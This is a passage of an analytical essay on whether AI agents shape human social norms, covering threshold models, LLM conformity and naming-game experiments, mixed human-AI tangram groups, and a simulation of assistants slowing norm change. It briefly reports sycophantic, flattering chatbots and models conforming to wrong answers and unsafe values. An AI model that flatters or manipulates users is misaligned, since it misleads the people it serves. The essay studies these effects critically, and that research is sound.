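The general rule is short. If r(t) is the share of people acting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when r no longer changes. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If their standard deviation, which measures how much people differ, is just under 12.2, about six of the 100 end up rioting. Just over 12.2, nearly everyone does.

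Real people are less exact than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replace the strict threshold with a probability of acting:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group already acting, and a larger m makes people stick more strictly to their thresholds. With m at 0.2, one of the values Macy and Evtushenko use, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees a single rioter has about a 45 percent chance of joining. So the altered crowd could easily get past its gap without a machine. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness like this makes the outcome depend much less on exactly who is in the crowd. A single artificial participant is decisive mainly in groups where people wait for a precise number of others.

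### Agents that join in early

In November 2026, press reports said that even a small share of AI agents could amplify the spread of behavior through a social network. They were based on a paper that Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues from the University of Zurich and Corvinus University of Budapest published in *npj Complexity* on November 6. *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Век, describes the study as an experiment on language models and a simulation.

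The experiment reused data from two earlier studies of people. In one, 277 people evaluated energy policies after learning, among other things, what share of others supported them. In the other, 284 people decided whether to switch to a new messaging app, knowing how many of their acquaintances already used it. Five language models did the same tasks. The models generally needed fewer examples of other people's choices than the human participants did before they made the same choice.

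The researchers then simulated how a behavior would spread through 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers, replacing a growing share of the members with AI agents. Across 155,520 runs, a larger share of agents led to wider adoption, and even a fairly small share made a difference. Unlike the extra participant in the square, these agents don't always act, but they join early. An agent with a threshold of 1 would fill the gap in the altered crowd just as well.

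However, the human participants in this study responded to information about other people, not AI agents, so we can't tell from their answers how much weight they would give to an agent that had switched apps. The study is good evidence that these language models follow others more readily than people do on such tasks, but the claim that the models would lead people to switch too is based on the simulation.

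### Conformity and conventions among language models

Other experiments also show that language models are quick to follow others. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, tested several models in groups of different sizes. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, explains that the agents chose between two meaningless options, with no right answer and no reward for agreeing. The agents could reach a consensus simply by adopting whichever option was popular. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that two follow-up papers found signs that the same tendency can lead models to accept wrong answers and unsafe values.

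A model might conform to a group because the others seem to know something or because it behaves as if it wanted their acceptance. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tried to separate the two in the simulated meetings described earlier. Social pressure affected the models differently. Attaching its name to its vote hardly changed how often GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, conformed, but it conformed much more often when the vote would also count in a performance review. To test the effect of information, the researchers asked the models which fruit to display in a room. Telling them that their colleagues had seen the room's walls and lighting increased conformity in five of the six models.

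*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how likely an agent was to adopt a claim as more of its peers endorsed it. Claims spread further in clustered networks, where an agent's contacts also know each other, than in random ones, which is typical of behavior that needs confirmation from several people. In a cluster, three agents who have heard a claim are likely to pass it to the same agent, while in a random network each would be talking to someone different.

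In the naming game described earlier, groups of 24 language model agents settled on a shared name although each agent saw only its own recent rounds. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, also examined which name won. When the two names were Q and M, agents without history picked each about half the time, but the groups settled on one far more often than the other.

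The cause was how the agents reacted to failure. An agent that matched its partner almost always repeated the name, and one that failed almost always switched to the partner's name. After two failures in a row, however, agents treated the two names differently. An agent based on Llama 3.1 that had tried M and then Q, and had just seen its partner play M, went back to M 85 percent of the time. With the names reversed, it went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. This preference did not appear in any agent's opening move, and testing a model by itself would have missed it. It grew as agents met others who already favored M.

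Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the rival name, to see how many it took to overturn a settled convention. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 percent of the group, depending on the model and on which name was already in place, so it would be unwise to quote any one figure as the tipping point for AI agents. The 2 percent result came from groups of 48, where one such agent was enough. In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 percent could change a convention, while estimates from studies of real social change range from 0.3 to 40 percent.

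Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might recognize the game from their training data and play out its well-known ending. They also thought it trivial that an agent repeats a name that has just succeeded. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that repeating a successful name makes agreement harder for the group as a whole, because different pairs first succeed with different names. When they asked the models about the game, every model assumed it was playing against one partner rather than a whole population. Their best evidence is that many groups abandoned the settled name when faced with a stubborn minority, whereas models acting out a remembered ending would have kept it.

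The reply is convincing on that point, but it concerns groups with no people in them. Results for one group size also don't necessarily carry over to another. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), a follow-up to the naming game, reports that interaction among models can magnify their individual biases, create new ones or reverse them, and that the effect doesn't change steadily as the group grows.

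### Describing a shape with people and machines

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and AI agents in the same groups. Each group had 24 members and played 40 rounds. In every round, the software paired members at random and showed them all the same tangram, a figure made of flat geometric pieces. Each member described it in one English sentence, then saw the partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. Higher scores earned the human players more money, which gave them a reason to converge on a common description, though nobody told them what it should be.

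The human players were students and others recruited from Chinese universities, and knew that a partner might be an AI. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can process images. Consensus strength is the average similarity between all sentences in the last round, where identical sentences would score 1.

| Share of AI agents | People | Agents | Consensus strength | Compared with the all-human group |
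|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | about 0.75 | 8.0% higher |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | 23.1% lower |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | about 0.59 | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | about 4% higher |

Agreement was stronger with a few agents, weaker with a larger minority of agents, and strong again with a large majority. Chen and colleagues explain this by who adapted to whom, which they measured by comparing each member's last sentence with the other side's opening sentences. In the group with three agents, the agents moved further towards the people than the people did towards them (0.82 compared with 0.58). This is to be expected if models readily follow a majority, although with only three agents it could be chance. When agents made up 33.3 percent or more of the group, the people moved significantly further than the agents. In the middle range, neither side moved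 far enough to meet the other.

The high score at 75 percent agents partly reflects agreement among the agents themselves. In a group of 24 with 18 agents, 153 of the 276 possible pairs consist of two agents. The agents described the shape in similar ways from the beginning, so they would have raised the average even if the six people had ignored them. The measure of movement provides the evidence that the people didn't ignore them.

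Chen and colleagues also traced where the final vocabulary came from. They took the words that appeared in each of the last five rounds and checked who had used them in the three rounds after they first came up, adjusting for the number of agents and people. The resulting score compares a typical agent with a typical person, and 50 percent means they contributed equally. The agents scored 60.7 percent when they made up a third of the group, which means that a typical agent used those words early on about one and a half times as much as a typical person.

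The agents' influence on ideas grew later than their influence on words. The researchers measured influence on ideas by grouping sentences by the objects, properties and relations they mentioned, then tracing these clusters in the same way. At 33.3 percent, the agents' score for ideas was about 0.6 times their score for words, below the level of an equal contribution. At 50 percent the ratio was 1.24, and at 75 percent all the surviving ideas came from the agents.

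The descriptions were very different. The people in the group with three agents settled on something like a sitting rabbit, while the group with 18 agents talked about triangles, squares and asymmetry. On a scale from 0 to 1, comparisons with real things fell from 0.80 to 0.05, and descriptions of actions fell from 0.39 to zero. The sentences also became more abstract and more often listed parts instead of describing a whole. Chen and colleagues argue that such descriptions are harder for newcomers to pick up. This is plausible, because "the rabbit" is easier to remember than a list of triangles, but they didn't test it with newcomers.

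### Stubborn, accommodating and weaker agents

The agents had two advantages. They started out similar to one another, because they all ran on the same model, and they changed less than people did. In the first 20 rounds, people took up more of their partners' wording than agents did. Both groups later became more stable, but the people's behavior shifted much more. A person who keeps adjusting to partners who all say much the same thing and barely change will tend to end up talking like them.

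Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the agents' instructions in groups that were one-third agents. When agents were told to imitate their partners, consensus strength stayed about the same, but the agents lost influence over ideas, with the ratio of ideas to words falling from 0.60 to 0.34. When agents were told to keep their own wording, they gained influence over ideas, with the ratio rising from 0.60 to 1.30, but consensus strength fell by a further 9.6 percent.

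This differs from the naming game, where stubborn agents who all pushed the same name could get a whole group to abandon its established convention. Chen and colleagues' persistent agents each kept to their own sentence, and the people they faced hadn't yet agreed on anything. People could also describe the shape in endless ways, while the naming game had only two names to choose from.

Replacing the model with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller version, brought consensus strength back up from 0.534 to 0.725. The smaller model couldn't keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, so people were less drawn to them and agreed more with each other. In this test, the more capable agents were more disruptive.

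The study's main weakness is its small number of groups. It had 127 human participants in eight conditions, which works out at one group of 24 for each condition. Members of a group influence one another, so one unusual early description could spread and shift the whole group's score. Granovetter's two crowds show how differently two nearly identical groups can turn out. A second group of 24 people might have scored well above or below 0.695, and the significance tests can't rule this out because they compare individuals. The differences in content between the rabbit and the triangles are probably too large to be due to chance, but the exact shares at which agreement falls and recovers are much less certain. All the groups also described the same shape, and all the agents came from one family of models.

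### Whether people count the machine

In the square, the artificial participant tipped the crowd only if people counted it. Chen and colleagues looked into this after the game by showing each person nine rounds from their own session. They asked whether the partner had been a human or an AI, and how willing the person would be to adopt the partner's description. People were less willing when they believed the partner was an AI, by almost half a point on a five-point scale after the researchers allowed for how similar the descriptions were. They were more willing when the partner's description was close to what the rest of the group was writing.

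People therefore seemed to give less weight to a machine but more to a majority, even when machines made up much of it. In the group with 18 agents, the reluctance reversed. But the six people in that group agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did. They had gone along with something they didn't much like, as employees might all keep to a reply time that none of them would have chosen.

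These answers don't establish that believing a partner is an AI makes people reluctant, because the participants guessed from the wording. Someone who dislikes "an asymmetrical arrangement of triangles" might reject it and also suspect that a machine wrote it, without the suspicion causing the rejection. To separate the effect of the belief from that of the wording, researchers would have to show the same sentence under different labels. Chen and colleagues recommend that systems disclose which members are AI, arguing that hiding it removes a protective reluctance. That may be good advice, but their experiment didn't vary disclosure.

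In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, Feng, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether a group of chatbots could create a norm of giving to charity among people who knew that the group wasn't real. Each participant read about the charity Save the Children and chose how much of a $5 payment to donate. They then joined a chat in which five agents argued for donating, using a mixture of prepared scripts and text from GPT-4, and afterwards they chose again. The researchers presented the agents as having the same ethnicity, gender, age and occupation as the participant in some chats but not in others.

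When the agents matched the participant, the average donation rose from $0.23 to $1.04, and 8 of 13 people gave more than before. When the agents were unlike the participant, it rose from $0.16 to $0.38, and 4 of 16 people gave more, but this rise could be due to chance. People with matching agents also felt more pressure and reported stronger norms of giving, both in what the group did and in what it approved of. One of them said, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same."

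Of these experiments, this one comes closest to studying a social norm, because it measured beliefs about approval as well as behavior, and the participants expected to pay. It suggests that people can treat a group of chatbots as something like a reference group, especially if the chatbots resemble them. But the "group" in the questions consisted largely of the agents, so a participant may have correctly reported that five chatbots favored giving without changing her mind about what other people do or expect.

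The study is also very small. Feng and colleagues recruited 17 people for each condition and excluded five who failed attention checks, four of whom had matching agents. That left 13 people with matching agents, so two or three generous ones could account for much of the rise. No group read the same arguments on a web page, talked to a single chatbot or chatted with five real people. The results therefore support a difference between similar and dissimilar agents, but provide little evidence about whether agents persuade better than a leaflet.

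### Simple bots and the missing comparison with tools

A machine can help a group without discussing anything. In 2017, Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis published an experiment that placed simple bots in networks of people. According to Macy and Evtushenko, it showed that random behavior can help a group solve a coordination problem by jolting it out of a local equilibrium, a state that nobody can improve alone even though a better one exists.

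Suppose everyone in a network has to pick a color that none of their neighbors has. The players may get stuck with one clash that nobody can remove without creating another. If a bot occasionally picks a color at random, its neighbors have to reconsider, and the group may then find a solution. The bot can affect what the group does because the players have to respond to its choices, even though it doesn't understand the puzzle, remember its neighbors or try to persuade them.

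If AI agents change a group's behavior, that doesn't show that their conversation, goals or adaptability caused the change. A fair test would replace the agents with something simpler in the same group. In the shape game, a program could submit one fixed sentence about triangles in every round, or a writing assistant could suggest descriptions to the players without taking part. If the group with the fixed sentence ended up with triangles just as often, the agents' ability to respond would matter little. Chen and colleagues' more stubborn agents come closest to such a program, though they were still language models that wrote a new sentence each round. Their groups agreed less than groups with ordinary agents, so responding to partners may help a group converge.

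The systems in these experiments also had little of the autonomy that separates Assistant C from Assistant B. Software controlled when they spoke and to whom. They wrote a sentence or picked a letter when asked, and could not contact a reluctant member privately, wait for a better moment or stay on after the session. They adapted to their partners, however, and in the games they worked towards a score. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about machines that take part in a group's exchanges, but hardly any about ones that choose their own steps.

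Most of these experiments were also brief. Forty rounds at about a minute each take less than an hour, and the donation study lasted about half an hour, whereas the experiments on individual chatbot users ran for up to four weeks. Most of the group experiments produced a convention, such as a shared description, rather than a norm. None of the mixed groups had to follow a demanding rule, like the one about late replies, long enough for it to become established.

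Experiments outside the laboratory could fill some of these gaps. *Field Experiments of Social Influence and Contagion with AI-Assisted Bots* (Oda, Tsvetkova and colleagues, 2025) sets out a comparison of AI agents and humans on Reddit, Wikipedia and DonorsChoose, a site where people pay for school projects. One hypothesis is that an AI agent has less influence than a person when it gives no convincing reason for its request. Testing this would directly measure how much weight people give a machine when they have their own habits and know one another's.

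## The argument that agents shape norms in ways tools do not

Without an experiment that directly compares AI agents with simpler tools, the claim that agents affect social norms in a special way rests on an argument with four premises:

1. People learn what is normal largely from how others act and react.
2. A system that starts exchanges, pursues ends and adjusts to responses supplies actions and reactions, while a tool supplies only means for people to use.
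3. People take the system's actions and reactions as evidence of what is normal.
4. One model's dispositions recur across a vast number of conversations, so its influence adds up instead of cancelling out.

If all four hold, an agent can push norms in a direction set by its own tendencies, such as answering early or taking its user's side.

The first premise is close to Bicchieri's account of how people form expectations, and few would reject it outright. But people also learn norms from things. A newcomer who sees a path worn across a lawn can tell that people walk there, even when nobody is on it. Tools can leave similar evidence, so the premise supports a difference between agents and tools only if agents supply much more of the evidence people learn from.

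### Whether the conduct belongs to the agent

*Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) lends some support to the claim that AI systems supply real reactions. It argues that talking with a chatbot is a genuine conversational activity, not a simulated one, whether or not the chatbot understands what it says. On that view, a critical reply to a user's plan is a real part of the conversation, and the user can treat it as disapproval. The article also warns against thinking of the chatbot as a person.

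The usual objection is that an agent is a mere instrument because its goals belong to a user or a company. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, use a legal version of this idea to defend agents that visit websites for people. They argue that a delegate needs no rights of its own because someone else is exercising their rights through it. By that reasoning, when Assistant C reminds a slow colleague, the employee has reminded her. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents*, point out that the developer is also always a third party to the relationship.

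Yet instructions leave gaps, and an agent has to fill them. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a lawyer who asks an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. The assistant doesn't recognize that only the in-house team should see it, and causes a privacy breach that neither the lawyer nor the developer wanted. They also describe a real case from November 2022, when an Air Canada chatbot mistakenly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare. A tribunal later held the airline to the offer, even though nobody at the airline had decided to make it.

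C is in a similar position. It has been told to keep the inbox clear, so it has to decide how long to wait before reminding a colleague. Suppose it chooses two days, and the office comes to treat that as the limit. The employee should be responsible for the reminders, but neither she nor the company that sells C chose the standard. Some tendencies are unwelcome even to the developer, as sycophancy was to OpenAI in 2025. So a disposition counts as an agent's "own" if the agent has it, however it got it.

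Another objection is that agents and tools differ only in degree. A library computer that emails people about overdue books has every feature on the list to some degree. It writes without prompting, picks out the late borrowers and stops when the book comes back, yet hardly anyone would call it an agent. It differs from C mainly because a librarian chose the due date. Even this is a difference of degree, because Assistant B also has to choose a tone when the employee asks for a refusal without saying how blunt to be.

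This objection refutes the claim that tools supply *only* means. It does not refute the weaker claim that agents supply far more conduct than tools do and that people decide less of it case by case. Differences of degree can still have large effects. In Granovetter's model of a crowd, slightly raising one person's threshold for joining in prevents a riot.

### Whether people discount what a machine does

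People may give little weight to machines. In Chen and colleagues' shape game, participants were less willing to adopt a description when they thought an AI had written it.

Discounting evidence from machines protects a norm less as machines supply more of the evidence. Suppose an employee sees 50 replies a week, 20 of them from assistants, and counts each assistant's reply as half a reply. Assistants then supply 10 of the 40 units of evidence, or 25 percent. If they write 45 of the 50 replies, their share rises to about 82 percent at the same discount. She would have to ignore them almost completely to keep learning the norm mainly from people.

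She also has to know which replies to discount, which is hard when C signs with a colleague's name. If every assistant identified itself, this premise would be much weaker, at least for evidence about what people do. Disclosure may do less to counter flattery, whose effects didn't depend on the stated source in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

### How one model's influence adds up

Suppose 10,000 people each ask a different friend how soon to answer a message. The friends typically suggest replying four hours earlier or later than is usual, with no shared bias toward either. These differences nearly cancel across the group, so the average shift is typically about 4/√10,000 hours, or 2.4 minutes.

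Now suppose they all ask the same model, which leans 15 minutes early. Everyone gets a push in the same direction, and adding more people doesn't shrink it. In general,

average push = b + (average of the individual differences)

where b is the leaning that all the advice shares. The individual differences average out as the group grows, but b doesn't.

The objection that modern assistants scatter their influence by adapting to each user holds only if adapting also removes the leaning their advice has in common. If the model in this example tailors its advice by four hours either way, the average push is still about 15 minutes.

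Conversations tailored to each person can even serve a common aim. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4, given basic facts about its opponent, was more persuasive than human debaters 64 percent of the time. It also cites a study in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. People hold such beliefs for different reasons, so the conversations presumably varied a good deal, but belief still fell on average.

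Models from different companies may also share a leaning. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked models from several families for a metaphor about time. Every model gave one of two answers.

In an office of forty people, rather than a group of 10,000, ordinary differences in advice would typically shift the average by 38 minutes, enough to hide a leaning of 15 minutes. A model could therefore change the habits of a whole country without anyone in one office being able to tell.

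Premise four is probably the best supported, but it also applies to tools, since everyone who uses the same autocomplete program gets the same leaning. If agents shape norms in ways tools do not, it must be because they supply more conduct and people learn from it.

### Removing C's properties one at a time

Suppose C keeps its notes and its aim but acts only when the employee presses a button. It is then no longer autonomous, and the premise that it supplies actions and reactions fails for her colleagues, because she again decides when to write to them. Much less changes for the employee herself, since chatbots that only answer can still shift their users' opinions, as the persuasion experiments showed. Autonomy therefore matters most for people who never chose to use C.

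If C loses its goal instead, it might still answer every message after five minutes as a fixed routine. On a strict reading, the same premise fails because C no longer pursues an end. But colleagues still see quick replies, and every copy of C follows the same routine, so C still puts pressure on the reply rule. That pressure would be harder to resist if C had kept its goal, because a C with the goal of clearing the inbox might start copying in colleagues' manager if they ignored its reminders.

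Without adaptability, C sends its replies and reminders the same way in every office and can't learn from complaints. This mainly undermines the premise that people take its conduct as evidence of what is normal. Its behavior would be the same whatever the local norm was, so colleagues who notice this have good reason to ignore it. But the claim that its influence adds up becomes stronger, because all the copies now behave identically. In the naming game, agents that never changed their choice could overturn a group's convention.

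For the argument to hold, C therefore has to adapt enough for colleagues to take its conduct seriously, but not so much that it only copies what each office already does.

Frequent contact is separate from the three properties. A radio in a kitchen may play all day without having a goal or responding to the cook. Gabriel and colleagues expect assistants to become near-constant companions, much as smartphones are, and note that people already maintain relationships with chatbots for months or years. They give the example of Replika, a companion chatbot. In 2023 its developer altered many long relationships at once with a software update that reportedly left many users devastated. One compared the change to a partner being "lobotomized".

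Contact with an AI system seems to have some effect of its own. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants became less satisfied with their social lives after three weeks with a flattering chatbot that never started a conversation and had no memory of earlier ones. The argument should therefore list contact as a separate condition. Autonomy is still relevant because a system that can start conversations can make contact more frequent, whereas a tool is used only when someone chooses to use it.

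### A simulation of assistants and changing norms

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of what might happen if everyone had a personal assistant. Each of the model's 1,000 simulated people has values represented by a list of 60 numbers, 40 about matters that concern the whole society and 20 about the person's own community. Another list, E, represents the values that would serve people best under current conditions. E drifts slowly and sometimes jumps, as when a new technology makes an old custom impractical.

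At each step, a person's values V and the assistant's record of those values, M, change as follows:

V(t+1) = V(t) + random change + w_soc × (neighbors' average − V) + α × (M − V) + w_learn × (E − V)

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) × M(t) + λ × V(t)

In the first line, people experiment a little, move towards their neighbors and towards what the assistant has recorded about them, and learn from experience what works. α measures how strongly the assistant influences its user, and λ measures how quickly it updates its record. By default, α and λ are 0.1, and w_soc and w_learn are 0.05.

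The rule is easier to follow for a single value, without the neighbors and the random change. Suppose an employee thinks a reply is due within 24 hours, her assistant has recorded this, and conditions suddenly call for 8 hours. In the first step, experience changes her belief by 0.05 × (8 − 24) = −0.8 hours, to 23.2, while the record stays at 24. In the second step, experience lowers her belief by another 0.76 hours, but the assistant moves it back up by 0.1 × (24 − 23.2) = 0.08, so she ends at 22.52 instead of 22.44. The difference is only about five minutes at this point, but it grows because the record keeps lagging behind her belief.

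The table shows what the equations imply over a longer period at the default settings. The last column uses an extension in which conditions (E) also respond to people, as a norm does. The extension assumes that E moves towards the population's average values at a rate of 0.05 per step. The column compares the resulting speed of change with the speed that outside pressures alone would produce.

| Assistant's influence (α) | Steps behind when conditions drift steadily | Steps to close half the gap after a jump | Speed of change when conditions also follow people |
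|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 25 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 80 | 14% |

Assistants therefore slow changes in what people think, and if norms depend on what people think, assistants slow changes in norms too. Tomašev and colleagues call this second effect "double stagnation". In their simulations, recovery from a jump took much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, that is, when an outdated record had a strong influence.

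People in the model may not notice the problem, because they judge an assistant by how well it matches them. Under steady drift, the distance between a person and her assistant depends on how fast conditions change and how quickly the assistant learns, but not on α. At the default settings, this distance is so small that she would use the assistant 99.8 percent of the time even if she were 120 steps out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". In their model, sycophancy makes the trap worse by hiding part of the mismatch.

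They warn of "value lock-in", but in the basic version of their model the lock-in is temporary. Once conditions stop changing, the assistant's record catches up with the user and its influence on them disappears. In one run, a strongly influenced population seemed stuck after a large jump, but the run ended 120 steps later. If its other settings were the defaults, over a third of the gap would have remained at that point and would have closed later.

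This basic version supports the personalisation objection. Each assistant draws its user towards that user's own past, so the assistants have no shared leaning. They can delay a change in norms but can't determine its direction. They push in a common direction only when Tomašev and colleagues add a fixed set of developer-chosen values that every assistant's record also moves towards.

Suppose the best values for two communities are +1 and −1, and a developer's values are 0. If the assistants' records move towards the developer's values as quickly as towards the user's, and the two have no contact, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5, half as far apart as their best values. If they also influence each other by the default amount, they settle at +0.25 and −0.25. The pull towards 0 persists after conditions stop changing.

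The simulation can't show how strong any of these effects are in real life. It assumes that assistants influence their users, that everyone has one and that they all work alike. It also assumes that people should move towards E, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that a pull towards older values might then protect people. Their proposed remedy, in which an assistant loosens its influence when its user falls out of step with conditions, has the same difficulty, because the assistant would first need to identify those conditions and judge whether people should adapt to them.

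The simulated assistants also lack most of what makes C an agent. They have no goals beyond reflecting their users, and the equations don't depend on who starts a conversation. Adaptability is the only agent property they clearly have, and more of it makes them less influential, because a record that updates faster holds its user back less. The equations would fit a chatbot with a memory just as well as C, so the results are better evidence about stored memory and shared developer values than about agency.

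### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the values the company wants them to have. Its main authors, Askell and Carlsmith, write that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging people towards its views "could have an outsized effect on society compared with a single individual". They also note that one model's errors can recur across many conversations and become harder to correct.

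They therefore ask Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking. By default, it should not volunteer opinions on contested political topics, though it may still call a false claim false. They also suggest a test for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects would upset the person if they found out, something has probably gone wrong.

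Anthropic also holds Claude to a stricter rule about honesty because Claude talks to so many people. Many people think it is fine to say they love a gift they dislike, but Anthropic says Claude should not tell even that kind of lie. The company says Claude is in an "unusually repeated game", in which a lie that seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

Anthropic worries that Claude could make people's views more uniform, yet it has deliberately made Claude avoid the polite lies that ordinary manners allow. If the four premises are right, this could make such lies seem less normal among people. Alternatively, people may decide that machines follow different rules. Either result would be evidence about whether people learn norms from AI systems.

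The honesty rules would also affect an assistant like C if it ran on Claude. By default, Claude should never deceive users into thinking they are talking with a human, and it should basically never deceive anyone it interacts with. The second rule covers the designer who gets C's emails, because she interacts with C even though she isn't its user. Whether signing the employee's name deceives her is debatable, since secretaries have long drafted letters for other people to sign.

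OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment where their instructions run out. Two of the Model Spec's five core values bear on social influence. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting "human agency" means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. "Care" includes following relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI added default behaviors for both values.

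Telling a model to follow norms doesn't prevent it from changing them. Suppose everyone in an office uses the same AI model to answer mail, and each copy estimates the usual reply time from recent mail, then replies 5 percent faster to be safe. The next estimate is based on those faster replies. After 14 rounds, the usual reply time has fallen by about half, even though each copy stayed within 5 percent of the norm it estimated in each round.

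The instruction is also hard to apply when a norm is changing or two groups disagree about it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the document's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. He finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. It has also dropped most of its detailed rules on style, so more of the model's manner depends on the dispositions it acquires in training.

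Both documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. Askell and Carlsmith say this about Claude. Anthropic's writing about outsized influence shows that it takes the possibility seriously, but isn't evidence that such influence has occurred.

### Rules for agents, and AI that does not converse

Gabriel and colleagues suggest that an agent should never do anything that would be illegal for its user to do. This rule would help prevent fraud or stalking but would hardly protect norms, since behavior that can change them, such as answering every email within five minutes, is often legal. They say more about norms when they discuss relationships with AI agents, which they think should benefit users, respect their autonomy, show appropriate care and support their long-term flourishing. They also think users should control how deep and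 intense the contact becomes, and that the system should add to users' human relationships without replacing them.

These aims protect the person who uses the agent. The people who receive C's emails have no relationship with C that they could adjust, and C could serve its user well while making everyone else hurry. Gabriel and colleagues do say agents should fit societal norms as well as users' interests. They also call for randomized trials of long-term use, which could measure effects on colleagues if researchers recruited whole offices instead of individual users.

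Pattison and colleagues propose three principles for agents on the web. People should be able to delegate any access they have to an agent, agents and websites should be open with each other, and websites should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, using the mildest restrictions that work. The principles concern access to websites, not social influence, but the openness principle would also be useful in an office. Under it, C would state that it is an AI agent and name the employee it works for, so colleagues could decide how much weight to give its replies.

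The principle of delegation fits less well. Every employee may answer her own mail quickly, so under this principle her assistant may too. If forty such assistants together make a next-day reply look rude, nobody has done anything wrong. A rule about what each person may delegate can't address a problem that arises only from the assistants' combined effect.

Ghosh and colleagues would rather change the kind of AI that companies build. They object to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and favor a variety of systems, including tools for specific tasks, with institutional safeguards around them. They point to older specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A search engine lists sources that may disagree, they argue, while a chatbot usually gives a single answer without the alternatives, which steers users towards popular views. The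 conversational form also encourages people to trust and cooperate with a chatbot as they would with a competent person, even when they know it is automated.

This proposal would remove much of what people learn from, according to the argument, because a system that doesn't converse has fewer ways to praise, scold or excuse anyone. It would do less about repetition. A drafting tool that offers everyone the same single draft also steers its users toward the same wording, and the remedy is to show several drafts. An agent can affect a norm without conversation, too. If C stopped writing emails and only managed the calendar, it could still fill the first free slot it found, and people in the office might soon think it normal to meet at seven in the morning.
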